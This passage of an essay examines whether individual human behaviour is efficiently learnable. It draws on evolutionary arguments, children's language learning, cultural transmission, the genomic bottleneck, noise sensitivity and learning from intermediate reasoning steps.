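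Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, would reject the argument at an earlier point. They dispute the use of the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, according to which a universal computer can simulate any physical process, and hold that humans are complex systems whose behaviour no model we can build will capture. If they are right, the second step of the intuitive argument about brains is false, and the dilemma doesn't arise because its computational description of evolution may be wrong. But complexity alone doesn't show that they are right, since many features of complex systems are easy to predict, and an imitator has to match only people's behaviour.

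### How much luck evolution needed

The second half of Guerzhoy's dilemma, an exponentially unlikely event, is harder to dismiss than it seems. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare the hypothesis that human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life with the hypothesis that it develops on only one such planet in 10^1000. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. This is an *observation selection effect*, because where evolution fails to produce intelligence, nobody exists to observe the failure.

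How much we can infer from our existence about how easily intelligence evolves depends on how to reason from the fact that one is an observer, which is disputed. According to the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Every member of that group comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so our existence favours neither easy nor hard evolution. The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This multiplies the odds of easy evolution over hard evolution by 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion almost without evidence. Under the same assumption, anyone who starts with a positive probability that there are infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

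Without the Self-Indication Assumption, one has to look for facts that observers weren't bound to find. One is that complex learning, memory and tool use evolved several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Crows and elephants also evolved impressive abilities on branches separate from ours. These abilities therefore probably didn't require extraordinary luck once nervous systems existed. The origin of the nervous system could still have been a rare accident, as could the step from a crow's abilities to a human's.

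The timing of human evolution provides further evidence. A *hard step* is one that takes longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. The probability of completing n hard steps by time t is roughly proportional to t^n, so planets that complete them tend to do so late. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and might have remained habitable for another 1.1 billion. With seven hard steps, only about 21 per cent of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early. The figure falls to about 1 per cent for twenty steps and less than one in a billion for a hundred. Human evolution therefore probably didn't involve a long series of hard steps. Intelligence could still be extremely rare, since even one step could be improbable enough to make it so.

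Which features observers need matters for learnability, because observation selection gives reason to expect an improbable feature only if observers need it. Shulman and Bostrom give echolocation as an example of a feature observers don't need. If it were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably not find it on Earth. The same reasoning applies to a cipher in the brain, which intelligent observers presumably don't need either. If people do have one, it was probably fairly easy to evolve or came with another feature that was.

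### Searching for a mind and learning one

Knowing exactly how hard it was for intelligence to evolve would not settle whether human behaviour is learnable, because producing a mind by search and learning one from its behaviour are different problems. A search can test as many variants as its resources allow and succeeds if it finds any design that performs well, but it has no examples of a finished mind to work from. A learner has such examples, but it must match the particular people who produced them.

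Either problem can be hard while the other is easy. The cipher chip is easy to produce but hard to learn. Finding a safe's ten-digit combination by trial and error takes five billion attempts on average, but anyone who sees the owner enter it once can repeat it.

The difference in computation could be enormous for minds too. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. A more efficient search might reduce this by many orders of magnitude, but they could not say how many. Training Centaur took a tiny fraction of that computation, even including the training of the language model it was built on. That language model didn't have to rediscover language, because its training data contained the results of human evolution and culture.

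The amount of luck evolution needed doesn't determine whether the resulting behaviour is easy to learn. Behaviour that is easy to copy could have taken extraordinary luck to evolve, and individuals with unlearnable secrets could have evolved without any luck.

### Selection for unpredictable behaviour

Evolution might have produced such secrets if animals benefited from being hard to predict. Many prey animals flee by zigzagging, spinning, looping or bouncing, and groups may scatter in several directions. Biologists call this *protean behaviour*, which is irregular enough to stop another animal from predicting it in detail. On this view, the irregularity is an adaptation that makes it harder for predators to learn countermeasures.

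Miller's *Protean Primates* extends the idea to social life. The ability to predict and manipulate others is useful to primates, but once some individuals have it, the rest benefit from being unpredictable. Similarly, game theory shows that the best strategy in many competitive games is to choose moves at random with specific probabilities.

*The Red Tooth Hypothesis* (2009) comes closest to the idea of individual keys. It describes a simulation in which predators learn while prey evolve escape sequences that vary within the population, and suggests that this interaction may help explain why so many animals reproduce sexually. A predator that has learned one animal's sequence may be wrong about the next animal's. But an observer who saw the same animal escape repeatedly could learn its sequence, which is stored rather than generated by a cipher.

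The benefits of erratic escape are also less certain than biologists once thought. The University of Bristol's *Scientists use robots to reveal how predatory fish cope with unpredictable prey* describes an experiment in which real fish attacked robotic prey and overcame erratic escapes by adjusting their behaviour during the hunt. Unpredictability may not help prey much if predators can catch them without predicting their movements.

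Where unpredictability does help, noise generally works as well as a hidden rule. If a predator has to guess whether its prey will turn left or right, prey that turns at random escapes half the time against any predator. No cryptographic rule can guarantee a better result, because a predator that guesses at random will be right half the time. Noise needs no stored key or elaborate circuit, so it would usually evolve more easily. It also poses no problem for learnability, since a learner only has to match how often each turn occurs.

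A hidden rule has an advantage in special cases. Allies who shared a key could predict one another while remaining unpredictable to an enemy, but if keys were set at random in each individual, the allies would need some way to share them. An animal might also need to respond the same way whenever a situation recurred, without revealing its response in advance, though it is hard to think of a common natural situation that requires this.

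Even in these cases, a rule would only need to defeat the animals that try to predict it. A rabbit gains nothing by also defeating a computer with millions of recorded escapes, so a rule that fools every fox could still be learnable. Evidence that selection favours unpredictability is therefore weak evidence that it has favoured behaviour no efficient learner could learn.

### An assumption about evolution that would be enough

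Let r_s(x) be the response that a person with hidden state s gives in situation x, and let D be the distribution of situations that people meet today. The following assumption would be enough to make individual behaviour learnable:

*There is a class of functions, evolvable over D, that contains r_s for nearly every hidden state s that human evolution and development produce.*

Feldman's theorem implies that a single efficient learner could then learn to predict nearly everyone, given enough records of each person. If a fixed proportion of responses were random errors, equally likely in every situation, the learner would only need more data. An error rate of 20 per cent, for example, would shrink every correlation to 60 per cent of its size, so estimating it with the same relative accuracy would take about 2.8 times as many examples.

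The assumption rules out cryptographic keys, because a class containing all the keyed functions would not be evolvable. It requires that a search can approach a person's behaviour through a series of detectable improvements. A model that has most of a person's hidden state right should usually predict them better than a model that has less of it right. With a cipher, a model that has 127 of the 128 key bits right may still predict no better than chance.

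Some evidence for this gradual relationship comes from the part of the hidden state that people inherit. Natural selection can improve a design only if some small genetic changes have limited effects on how well it works. Relatives also tend to resemble each other in temperament and ability, close relatives more than distant ones, which would be surprising if every genetic difference completely changed a person's behaviour. But these similarities are in broad traits, and people's responses in particular situations could still be unlearnable.

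The evidence from evolution is much weaker for what people acquire during their lives. Genes allow people to memorise arbitrary information and follow arbitrary rules, as users of the password scheme do, so the assumption can't hold for every response. At best it could hold for nearly all of people's everyday responses, and nobody has shown that it does. One could test it on a long record of one person's choices by making small changes to a model and judging each change only by how well the model's predictions match the whole record. Success would be evidence for the assumption, but failure would be harder to interpret, because the search might have started from the wrong kind of model.

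## What being learned by children implies

Children learn much of human behaviour from the people around them. Almost every child acquires the language of its community, and according to *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, children learn the basic components in only about three years, although many people never master chess or calculus. A child's brain is a physical system of bounded size. If an efficient algorithm can reproduce what such a system does, as the second step of the intuitive argument holds, then at least one efficient learner for language exists.

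This argument is sounder than the general argument about efficient brains because it relies on the efficiency of the brain that learns the behaviour. The cipher chip has no equivalent of the child, since nobody has ever learned its answers by watching it.

A healthy infant can learn any of several thousand languages, depending on where it grows up. The argument would fail without this range, because a learner could have a single language built in, as Clark and Lappin (2013) note in *Complexity in Language Acquisition*.

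### Hard classes with learnable members

Kearns and Valiant proved that finite automata are hard to learn from examples if certain cryptographic problems are hard. Yet children learn languages too complex for a finite automaton to describe. Clark and Lappin call this an "apparent paradox" and resolve it by pointing out that a class can be hard to learn even if many of its members are easy. Human languages may all be among the easy ones.

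A simulated infant could learn English and still fail on many of the other distributions covered by the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues.

Clark and Lappin suggest that languages are easy to learn when their grammatical categories leave visible traces in the sentences themselves. One efficient method uses substitution to infer "I fed the dog" from "the cat slept", "the dog slept" and "I fed the cat". The rule is too simple for real languages, since it would also infer "the quickly swam" from "I ate fish", "I ate quickly" and "the fish swam". Later methods handle ambiguous words better by letting categories overlap. This kind of substitution fails on a keyed function, because two inputs with the same answer have nothing else in common.

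### How many words a child hears

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) estimates that young children hear about 1,537 words an hour from adults, or about 560,000 a month if they are awake twelve hours a day. The table compares children with language models. The figure for age twelve comes from *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which describes a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. The last figure comes from *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026).

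| Learner | Words heard or read |
|---|---|
| Child by age three | about 20 million, and at most 30 to 40 million |
| Child by age twelve | 24 to 84 million |
| Many current large language models | 1 to 10 trillion |

At 560,000 words a month, a child would need between 150,000 and 1.5 million years to hear as many words as these models read.

Frank investigated where the difference comes from, using parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say at different ages. If children accumulated evidence for each word at a constant rate, the odds that a child says a given word would rise by a third between 18 and 24 months. In the model fitted to the largest English dataset, the odds rise about 27-fold. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler may say "ibex" a day after hearing it a few times.

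Language models showed no such acceleration. Frank trained small models on up to 24 million words of recorded conversation with children. Each doubling of the data cut the part of the prediction loss that further training could remove by about a fifth, regardless of how much data the model had already received. Children's learning could accelerate because their memory and processing speed improve as they grow, or because they use words they know to work out new ones, though part of the acceleration may reflect a growing readiness to speak.

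When a model learns poorly from 20 million words, its learning method may therefore be at fault. Its data also contain less information than a child's, because a transcript leaves out what the child sees and touches. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of videos from individual children's lives. With more data, these models improved acceptably on grammar, but on meaning and knowledge of the world they improved less than models trained on synthetic text.

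### Culture as a filter

People can pass on only what they have managed to learn, so children's success isn't a coincidence. In *Language as shaped by the brain*, Christiansen and Chater (2008) ask why language is so well suited to being learned by the brain, rather than the usual question of why the brain is so well suited to learning language. They answer that languages adapted over many generations to how people think and learn.

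Suppose a village has two greetings and picks one each day by applying a keyed function to the date. Children who heard only the greetings couldn't work out the rule. Unless an adult told them the key, they would greet people at random or adopt a simpler rule, and the old custom would disappear.

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, observed this kind of filtering in an experiment. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, describes the design:

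1. The experimenters made up random strings of syllables as labels for 27 scenes, which combined three shapes, three colours and three movements.
2. A participant studied the labels for about half of the scenes and then had to label all 27.
3. That participant's answers became the language for the next participant, who saw a different selection.
4. The process continued for ten generations, in four separate chains that started from different random languages.

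A participant can't guess random labels for unseen scenes. But if each label has one part for shape, one for colour and one for movement, nine parts are enough for all 27 scenes, and a random half of the scenes will almost always contain all nine. Kirby and colleagues found that transmission error, the difference between each participant's labels and the previous participant's, fell over the generations as the languages became more structured.

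A language can also become easier to learn by losing distinctions. In the first experiment, many scenes came to share a label. When the experimenters removed such duplicates from the training material in a second experiment, the labels developed separate parts for different features of the scenes. Real languages are also under pressure to remain useful as well as learnable.

The filter also affects things other than language. In a study that Kirby describes, each person copied an abstract drawing from the previous participant's copy. The drawings became simpler over the generations if people drew from memory, but not if they could see the drawing they were copying. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* (Cornish, Dale and colleagues, 2017), participants recalled meaningless sequences, which developed statistical patterns like those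 of language as they passed from person to person.

But the filter applies only to what people learn by observation. A family can pass down a password or a secret recipe by telling the children, and an outsider who watches the family may never discover it.

### A short genome and a large brain

Cultural transmission makes behaviour learnable for people, but not necessarily for other learners. If every human genome contained the same 128-bit key and languages had come to depend on it, children would learn to speak easily, but a learner without the key might fail completely. How much a child's success implies about other learners therefore depends on what the child starts with.

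The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs (*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, 2024). Each is one of four types and carries at most two bits, so the genome holds at most about 6.4 billion bits. *Lost in translation* compares this to the content of an old compact disc. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that listing every connection in the human cortex would take at least 10^15 bits, more than 100,000 times as many. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, a co-author, calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*. Genes must therefore mostly specify general wiring rules, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours".

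Simple rules might seem too crude to give an animal specific abilities, such as a spider's ability to build a web. Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with artificial networks. They gave each neuron in a large network a binary label. A much smaller network, which stood for the genome, received the labels of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. They then repeated three steps:

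1. Train the large network on its task for a short time.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large one's connection strengths.
3. Replace the large network's connections with those that the small network calculates.

The table shows how accurately the resulting large networks classified new images before any further training. Guessing would give 10 per cent.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
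|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network played the video game BeamRider almost perfectly from the start, even with about 3,500-fold compression. With 4.9-fold compression, a simulated cheetah ran almost as well at the start as after full training. The method is not a realistic model of evolution, because it feeds what the large network learned back into the "genome".

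On the photographs, networks with the compressed start began ahead of ordinary networks but didn't learn faster, improving along the same curve. The start helped with some new tasks but not others. Networks starting with connections compressed from the digit task learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than ordinary networks, but connections compressed from the photograph task cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one.

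A short genome does limit how many examples are needed to identify the human starting point. Suppose the genome determined a program that perfectly predicted people's yes-or-no responses from a full record of their experiences. By the counting argument used earlier for short programs, about 450 billion examples would be enough to single out a program with an error rate below one per cent. The examples could come from many people, since human genomes are nearly identical, and 450 billion is fewer than 60 for each person alive. The estimate ignores chance events in development, and no full record of anyone's experiences exists.

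The genome's length does not usefully limit the computation. Its 6.4 billion bits could hold 50 million 128-bit keys, and searching for even one such key is infeasible. Simple wiring also does not guarantee that the function is easy to learn. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that networks generated through a genomic bottleneck keep a simple structure even when their task is to compute parities, which are not evolvable in Valiant's model.

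### The cost of finding the right biases

Because children learn language, we know that an efficient learner for it exists, but not how hard such a learner is to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals to produce the human brain. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find suitable inductive biases for human-like AI, but notes that nobody has proved this.

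Unlike a cryptographic key, the human starting point isn't secret, since biologists can read a genome. In principle, one could simulate the development of an infant instead of searching for a new learner. Nobody understands development well enough to do this, and the simulation might take an enormous amount of computation.

How hard the search is depends on how specific the biases have to be. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) argues that feasible learning requires a restricted set of hypotheses, because every known method for learning all computable languages needs an infeasible amount of time and data. Clark and Lappin reply to arguments of this kind that a learner can be limited in what it learns without having that limit built in. Their example is a learner that memorises sentences. It can represent any finite language, but if it sees only 1,000 sentences, it can't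 learn a language that has a million, even though no limit on size was built into it.

I find no conflict between these claims if the required preference is general and weak.

Models of cultural transmission suggest that languages may become more regular by being passed from learner to learner. In one model that Kirby describes, each learner slightly prefers regular languages and picks the language that is most probable given its data. After many generations, the languages are far more regular than one would expect from this slight preference. The strength of the preference doesn't affect how regular they become, but giving each learner less data makes them more regular.

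A further model let the preference evolve genetically. The population ended with a very weak preference and almost everyone speaking the same type of language, whether it began with no preference or a rigid one. If real languages developed this way, an artificial learner might need only a mild preference for simple patterns. However, one commentary on Christiansen and Chater, summarised in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, agrees that languages largely adapted to the brain but calls it "misguided" to rule out language-specific biases in advance.

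### Learners with a different starting point

Language models provide the best evidence that a learner doesn't need the human starting point to learn a language. They usually begin with random connection strengths and contain nothing copied from the genome, yet they learn to write fluently and can pass as human in short conversations. If languages depended on a key hidden in human genes, no efficient learner could have learned them from text alone. The models' success therefore rules out the shared key imagined above, at least for the parts of language they have mastered.

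Language models start with biases of their own, since researchers spent decades finding architectures and training methods that work. They also need at least 50,000 times as many words as a three-year-old has heard. More data can make up for less suitable biases, and vice versa. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that a model trained on a child-sized amount of text is shaped mostly by its architecture, training method and initial settings.

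Experiments with child-sized data may also understate how much processing the models do. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026), most such models train on their data three to ten times. Ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of training, although the number of different examples stays the same.

### Asking and observing

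Children can ask what something is called, or try out a sentence and see how people react. This could make their task fundamentally easier than learning from recorded language alone, just as being able to ask questions makes learning finite automata fundamentally easier.

For language, though, asking questions seems helpful rather than necessary. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) notes that children appear to learn mainly by exposure, without needing anyone to correct their mistakes. Language models acquire most of their command of language by predicting text that people wrote, without asking questions. Interaction may matter more for skills that are less well recorded in writing, such as comforting a friend.

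### Shared conventions and private state

What children learn from others is mostly conventions that many people share. A child can hear the same word from parents, neighbours and strangers, so anything peculiar to one speaker tends to average out. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* describes models trained on 100,000 words from the surroundings of varying numbers of children. Including more children improved the models' predictions of speech from the whole group but had no clear effect on their grammar. One would expect this if households share a grammar but differ in what they talk about.

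Children don't necessarily learn a person's private state. A daughter may live with her mother for eighteen years and learn her language, recipes and manners without being able to work out her mother's passwords. To become a competent speaker, the daughter only has to understand what others say and produce suitable sentences of her own, which is a lower standard than correctly predicting her mother's next sentence.

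Cultural transmission doesn't filter private state for learnability either. Memories that a person never shares, and the effects of chance events in that person's development, disappear at death without anyone having to learn them. The child's success is therefore strong evidence that the shared part of behaviour is learnable, but only weak evidence that the rest is. Centaur's accuracy on participants left out of its training data suggests that the shared part is substantial in psychology experiments, but its size in everyday life is unknown.

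## Properties of brain computation that would be enough

Children's success does not show how well a learner could predict one individual. That depends on how the individual's brain combines stored information with the present situation to produce a response. Theorists have found several conditions that guarantee an efficient learner will succeed, and each rules out a working pseudorandom function. Three are plausible enough for brains to examine here: small changes in a situation might rarely change the response, the record might show the steps that led to the response, or complicated patterns of behaviour might build on simpler ones that are also visible.

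### Stability under noise

Let x be a situation described by n variables, each 1 or −1, and let f(x) be the response, also 1 or −1. Suppose x is drawn at random, with all combinations equally likely, and each variable is then flipped independently with probability γ. The *noise sensitivity* of f at rate γ is the probability that these flips change the response.

With three variables and γ = 0.1, the result of a majority vote changes 13.6 per cent of the time. A parity function, which multiplies the variables together, changes 24.4 per cent of the time, because any single flip reverses it. With 101 variables, the figures are about 20 per cent for the majority vote and almost exactly 50 per cent for parity.

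The difference comes from how the two functions are built up. Every function of this kind is a weighted sum of parity functions. The majority of three variables, for example, is ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃. The number of variables in a product is its *degree*, and the squares of the weights always add up to 1. Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio, in *Learning Intersections and Thresholds of Halfspaces*, use the formula

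noise sensitivity = ½ − ½ × Σ (1 − 2γ)^|S| × w_S²,

where the sum runs over all sets S of variables, |S| is the degree of the product and w_S is its weight. Majority has three quarters of its squared weight on degree 1 and one quarter on degree 3, which gives ½ − ½ × (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.512) = 0.136.

Because noise almost wipes out products of high degree, a stable function can have little weight on them. Klivans and colleagues prove that the squared weights on products of more than 1/γ variables add up to less than 2.32 times the noise sensitivity at rate γ. A learner can therefore concentrate on products of low degree, using an algorithm from Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993), in *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability*:

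1. For each product of at most k variables, multiply its value by the response in every example and take the average. This estimates the product's weight.
2. Add up the products, each multiplied by its estimated weight.
3. In a new situation, predict 1 if this sum is positive and −1 otherwise.

If the estimates are accurate, the error rate is at most about the squared weight of the products the learner ignored. There are roughly n^k products to check. If noise at rate γ changes the response with probability at most a constant times γ, then k proportional to 1/ε is enough for an error rate of ε, and the running time is n^(O(1/ε)). For a majority vote, or any other single threshold gate, that probability can grow as the square root of γ, and the running time bound becomes n^(O(1/ε²)).

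These bounds are polynomial for any fixed ε, but they can be enormous. With a constant of 1 and ε = 0.1, the learner needs products of up to 23 variables, and 100 variables give more than 10^22 such products. The bounds can also be much higher than necessary. For example, a learner can predict a majority vote almost perfectly from the single variables alone.

No pseudorandom function can be stable in this sense. Anyone who can query a function can compare its answers on a random input and on a noisy copy of that input. A truly random function with one-bit outputs gives different answers half the time, so a function whose answers differ noticeably less often can be distinguished from a random one.

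Linial and colleagues proved that circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates with a fixed number of layers have nearly all their weight on low degrees. A learner can learn these circuits from random inputs in slightly more than polynomial time, so the circuits cannot compute pseudorandom functions. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) lists later extensions, including circuits of this kind with a small number of threshold gates added. Klivans and colleagues showed how to learn any function of k threshold gates in time n^(O(k²/ε²)). But brains have billions of neurons, and when the number of threshold gates can grow with the input, a few layers can compute a pseudorandom function.

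### How stability disappears with depth

A network of stable parts can be unstable as a whole. Suppose people vote in groups of three, each group's result counts as one vote in a group of three at the next level, and so on. If one in ten of the original votes flips, the final result changes 14 per cent of the time after one level, 32 per cent after five levels and 45 per cent after ten, with 59,049 voters.

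Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, prove that if the parts of a tree-shaped hierarchy act on separate inputs, give yes-or-no outputs and are all at least a fixed distance from linear, the correlation between the hierarchy's outputs with and without input noise falls exponentially with depth. The parts don't have to be identical or specially chosen. Parts that pass on more than one bit can avoid this loss of correlation, for instance by carrying a copy of one input all the way to the top.

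Li and Mossel use this to show that some classes built from deep hierarchies are hard for agnostic learners that work from estimated averages. The nested vote itself is easier to learn, because each voter's choice still has a correlation of about 0.001 with the result after ten levels, which a learner could detect with several million examples. A noise-sensitive function therefore lacks one guarantee of learnability, but it may still be learnable.

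### Noise inside the brain

Some neuroscientists have concluded that the brain has to be stable because its parts are so noisy. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues studied the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. They estimated that a single extra spike, the brief electrical pulse with which a neuron signals, caused about 28 additional spikes in the neurons that received it. If the cortex amplifies such small disturbances, the exact pattern of spikes must contain a lot of noise. They inferred that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates, which average over many spikes.

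Later findings complicate this inference by showing that a small disturbance can spread and still carry information. *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* describes experiments in which researchers used light to trigger extra spikes in single neurons of awake mice. The spikes set off widespread responses, and the researchers could use these responses to work out where the disturbance had started, despite large fluctuations in the surrounding activity.

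Neurons are also noisier in some parts of the brain than in others. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded neurons in mice that were feeling objects with their whiskers. The number of spikes per touch varied less than it would if spikes occurred at random, and often varied as little as is theoretically possible.

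Spike timing that looks random may not be noise. In the model from *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, the output neurons follow a fixed rule, yet the intervals between their spikes look almost exactly like those of a random process. *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* argues against the view that only firing rates matter, and *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* describes the question as still under debate.

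Even if the cortex is very noisy, that is little evidence about noise sensitivity in the theorem's sense, because the theorem concerns changes to the situation, not disturbances inside the device. The voltages in a cipher chip fluctuate too, but each gate restores its output to a clean 0 or 1, so small fluctuations do not affect the chip's answer. Changing one input bit still changes the answer half the time. People can correct errors in a similar way by thinking in discrete symbols, such as words and digits, and checking their work. Someone with unreliable neurons can still do long division exactly, and their answer to a question can change completely if one digit is altered or the word "not" is added.

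Tolerance of blurred or incomplete input isn't enough either. A user of the mental password scheme can recognise a smudged picture, so smudges rarely change the response, but the responses are no easier to predict. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes all combinations of the variables are equally likely, and almost no random combination of pixels looks like a picture. If the variables are instead which pictures appear, the response is highly sensitive to them.

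Many everyday choices are probably stable even when the important features of a situation change. A person choosing a restaurant will often make the same choice if one price or one dish is different. Researchers could measure this stability by changing a few features at a time and recording how often people respond differently. If most responses were stable, this would be much better evidence for the assumption than measurements of neural noise. Researchers would still need a version of the theorem for the situations people really meet.

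### Learning from intermediate steps

Guerzhoy suggests that learning may become easier when the data include intermediate steps. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, gives a precise version of this idea. The learner sees examples that show every step of a computation in order, and learns to predict each step from the ones before it. If it can learn each step efficiently, it can learn the whole computation, because the errors at most add up. For example, the total error over 1,000 steps is at most 1 per cent if each step goes wrong no more than once in 100,000 cases.

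A circuit of threshold gates can carry out any efficient computation, and a single threshold gate is easy to learn from its inputs and outputs. Malach concludes that a very simple learner can learn any efficient computation from suitable step-by-step data.

The guarantee also covers pseudorandom functions. Suppose a gate in a keyed device outputs 1 only if an input bit and a key bit are both 1. For a fixed key, the gate either copies the input bit or always outputs 0. A few examples show which it does, and so reveal the key bit. The guarantee therefore allows a brain to contain a cipher, provided the learner can see the cipher's workings.

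The noisy parity machine described earlier also becomes easy to learn if the record includes its intermediate values. Suppose the machine computes the parity of 20 bits at secret positions among 100, and the record includes the running parity after each of the 20. The learner can find the positions one at a time by checking which bit best explains each change, with at most 100 candidates per step. This works even if one in ten of the recorded values is wrong. With only noisy final answers, the learner would have to choose among about 5 × 10^20 sets of positions, and nobody knows an efficient method.

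The task quickly gets harder as the record leaves out more steps. If the record shows the running parity only after every second secret position, the learner has to consider 4,950 pairs of bits at each step. If it shows the parity only after every tenth, the learner has to consider 1.7 × 10^13 sets of ten. Malach calls the number of intermediate steps a learner needs the *length complexity*, and proves that a learner can manage with fewer steps by doing more computation, as in this example.

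Malach also trained a fairly simple neural network to multiply four-digit numbers, using examples that showed the intermediate steps. It got 96.9 per cent of new problems exactly right. An earlier study had found that GPT-4 got 5.3 per cent right.

### One rule for every step

In Malach's theorem, each step could have its own rule, and the number of examples needed grew with the number of steps. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) improved on this result in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. They assume that the same rule produces every step, much as one brain produces all of a person's thoughts.

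One of their examples is a rule that computes each new bit as a weighted vote of the last d bits. If the record shows every bit, each one puts a linear constraint on the weights, and linear programming can efficiently find weights that satisfy all the constraints. If the record shows only the starting bits and the final one, no efficient learner can do even moderately better than chance for every such rule, provided RSA is secure, because repeated votes can simulate the threshold circuits that Kearns and Valiant proved hard to learn. Both cases require only a moderate number of examples, so the intermediate bits mainly reduce the computation needed for learning.

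Joshi and colleagues extend the positive result to all efficient programs by using Turing machines. At each step, a fixed table determines what a Turing machine writes, where it moves and which state it enters, based on its current state and the symbol in front of it. A learner given a record of every step can copy each table entry when the machine first uses it.

A machine with 100 states and three symbols has a table of 300 entries, which takes about 2,800 bits to describe. By the counting argument for short programs, about 190,000 recorded runs are enough for an error rate of 1 per cent, whether each run has a thousand steps or a billion. The learner's computing time grows only polynomially with the length of the runs.

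Researchers have since refined these bounds for a stricter standard, under which one wrong step makes the whole result wrong. According to *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), earlier work had removed the explicit dependence on the number of steps but increased the factor for the complexity of the rule. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) addresses the same problem, with the goal of simple, efficient learners. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) mentions bounds that depend on how much information the intermediate steps provide. All of this work concerns learners that see every step, which is the hardest condition to meet for people.

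### How much of human thought is on record

People do write down many intermediate steps. Schoolchildren show their working, mathematicians publish proofs, and programmers keep earlier versions of their code. For such tasks, a learner has many of the steps as well as the questions and answers, which may be part of why language models can learn to reason from text.

But most thinking leaves no trace outside the brain. Suppose someone speaks 16,000 words a day and each word carries about 10 bits of information. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even if each spiked only once every ten seconds, the brain would produce more than four billion spikes for every bit of speech. The learner may not need most of those spikes, since a coarser description of the steps could be enough. But as the parity example shows, each missing step can multiply the number of possibilities the learner must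 consider.

Neural recordings could in principle fill the gaps. If a record showed the inputs and output of every neuron, and each neuron acted roughly like a threshold gate, a learner could learn the neurons one by one, even in a brain that contained a cipher. The learner would also have to track how the connections change over time. Present methods are very far from this. Electrodes in human brains typically record a few hundred neurons at once, and brain scanners average over many thousands of neurons at each point.

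People's explanations of their reasoning can also be wrong. In an experiment published in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them gave position as a reason. A learner that took their explanations as the true intermediate steps would look for differences in quality that didn't exist.

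But stated steps can be useful even if they don't match the brain's actual process. A mathematician may find a proof through a vague visual idea and then write it up as a series of deductions. A learner that masters the deductions can still produce correct proofs. The steps only need to lead reliably to the response. They do in arithmetic and formal argument, but probably much less often when people choose stockings, friends or jokes.

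Joshi and colleagues leave open how much a learner can gain from a few complete records and many answers alone. They also ask how useful the records are if they come from processes that reach the same answers by different steps. Human data raise both problems, because full explanations are rare and people solve the same problem in different ways. Until someone answers these questions, the theorems support the claim that well-documented tasks are learnable, but not that most silent thought is.

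### Staircases and leaps

A learner that sees only responses may still succeed if complicated patterns build on simpler ones, as in the staircase function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ described earlier. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) define the general condition in *The staircase property*. A function written as a weighted sum of products of variables has the *staircase property* if you can remove one variable from each product of two or more variables and get another product in the sum. None of the weights may be too large or too small.

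They proved that a certain type of neural network can learn any such function in polynomial time from random inputs, as long as the number of products is polynomial. In an experiment with 30 variables, they trained a more standard five-layer network on the ten-step staircase from x₁ to x₁x₂…x₁₀. Its error fell almost to zero, and it learned the products in order of length. The same network learned nothing useful about x₁x₂…x₁₀ when trained on that product alone, without the nine shorter ones that lead to it.

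*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) measures how far a function is from having such a sequence by its *leap complexity*. This is the largest number of new variables that any of the function's products adds when the products are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The sum z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has a leap complexity of 1, and the single product z₁z₂z₃z₄ has a leap complexity of 4.

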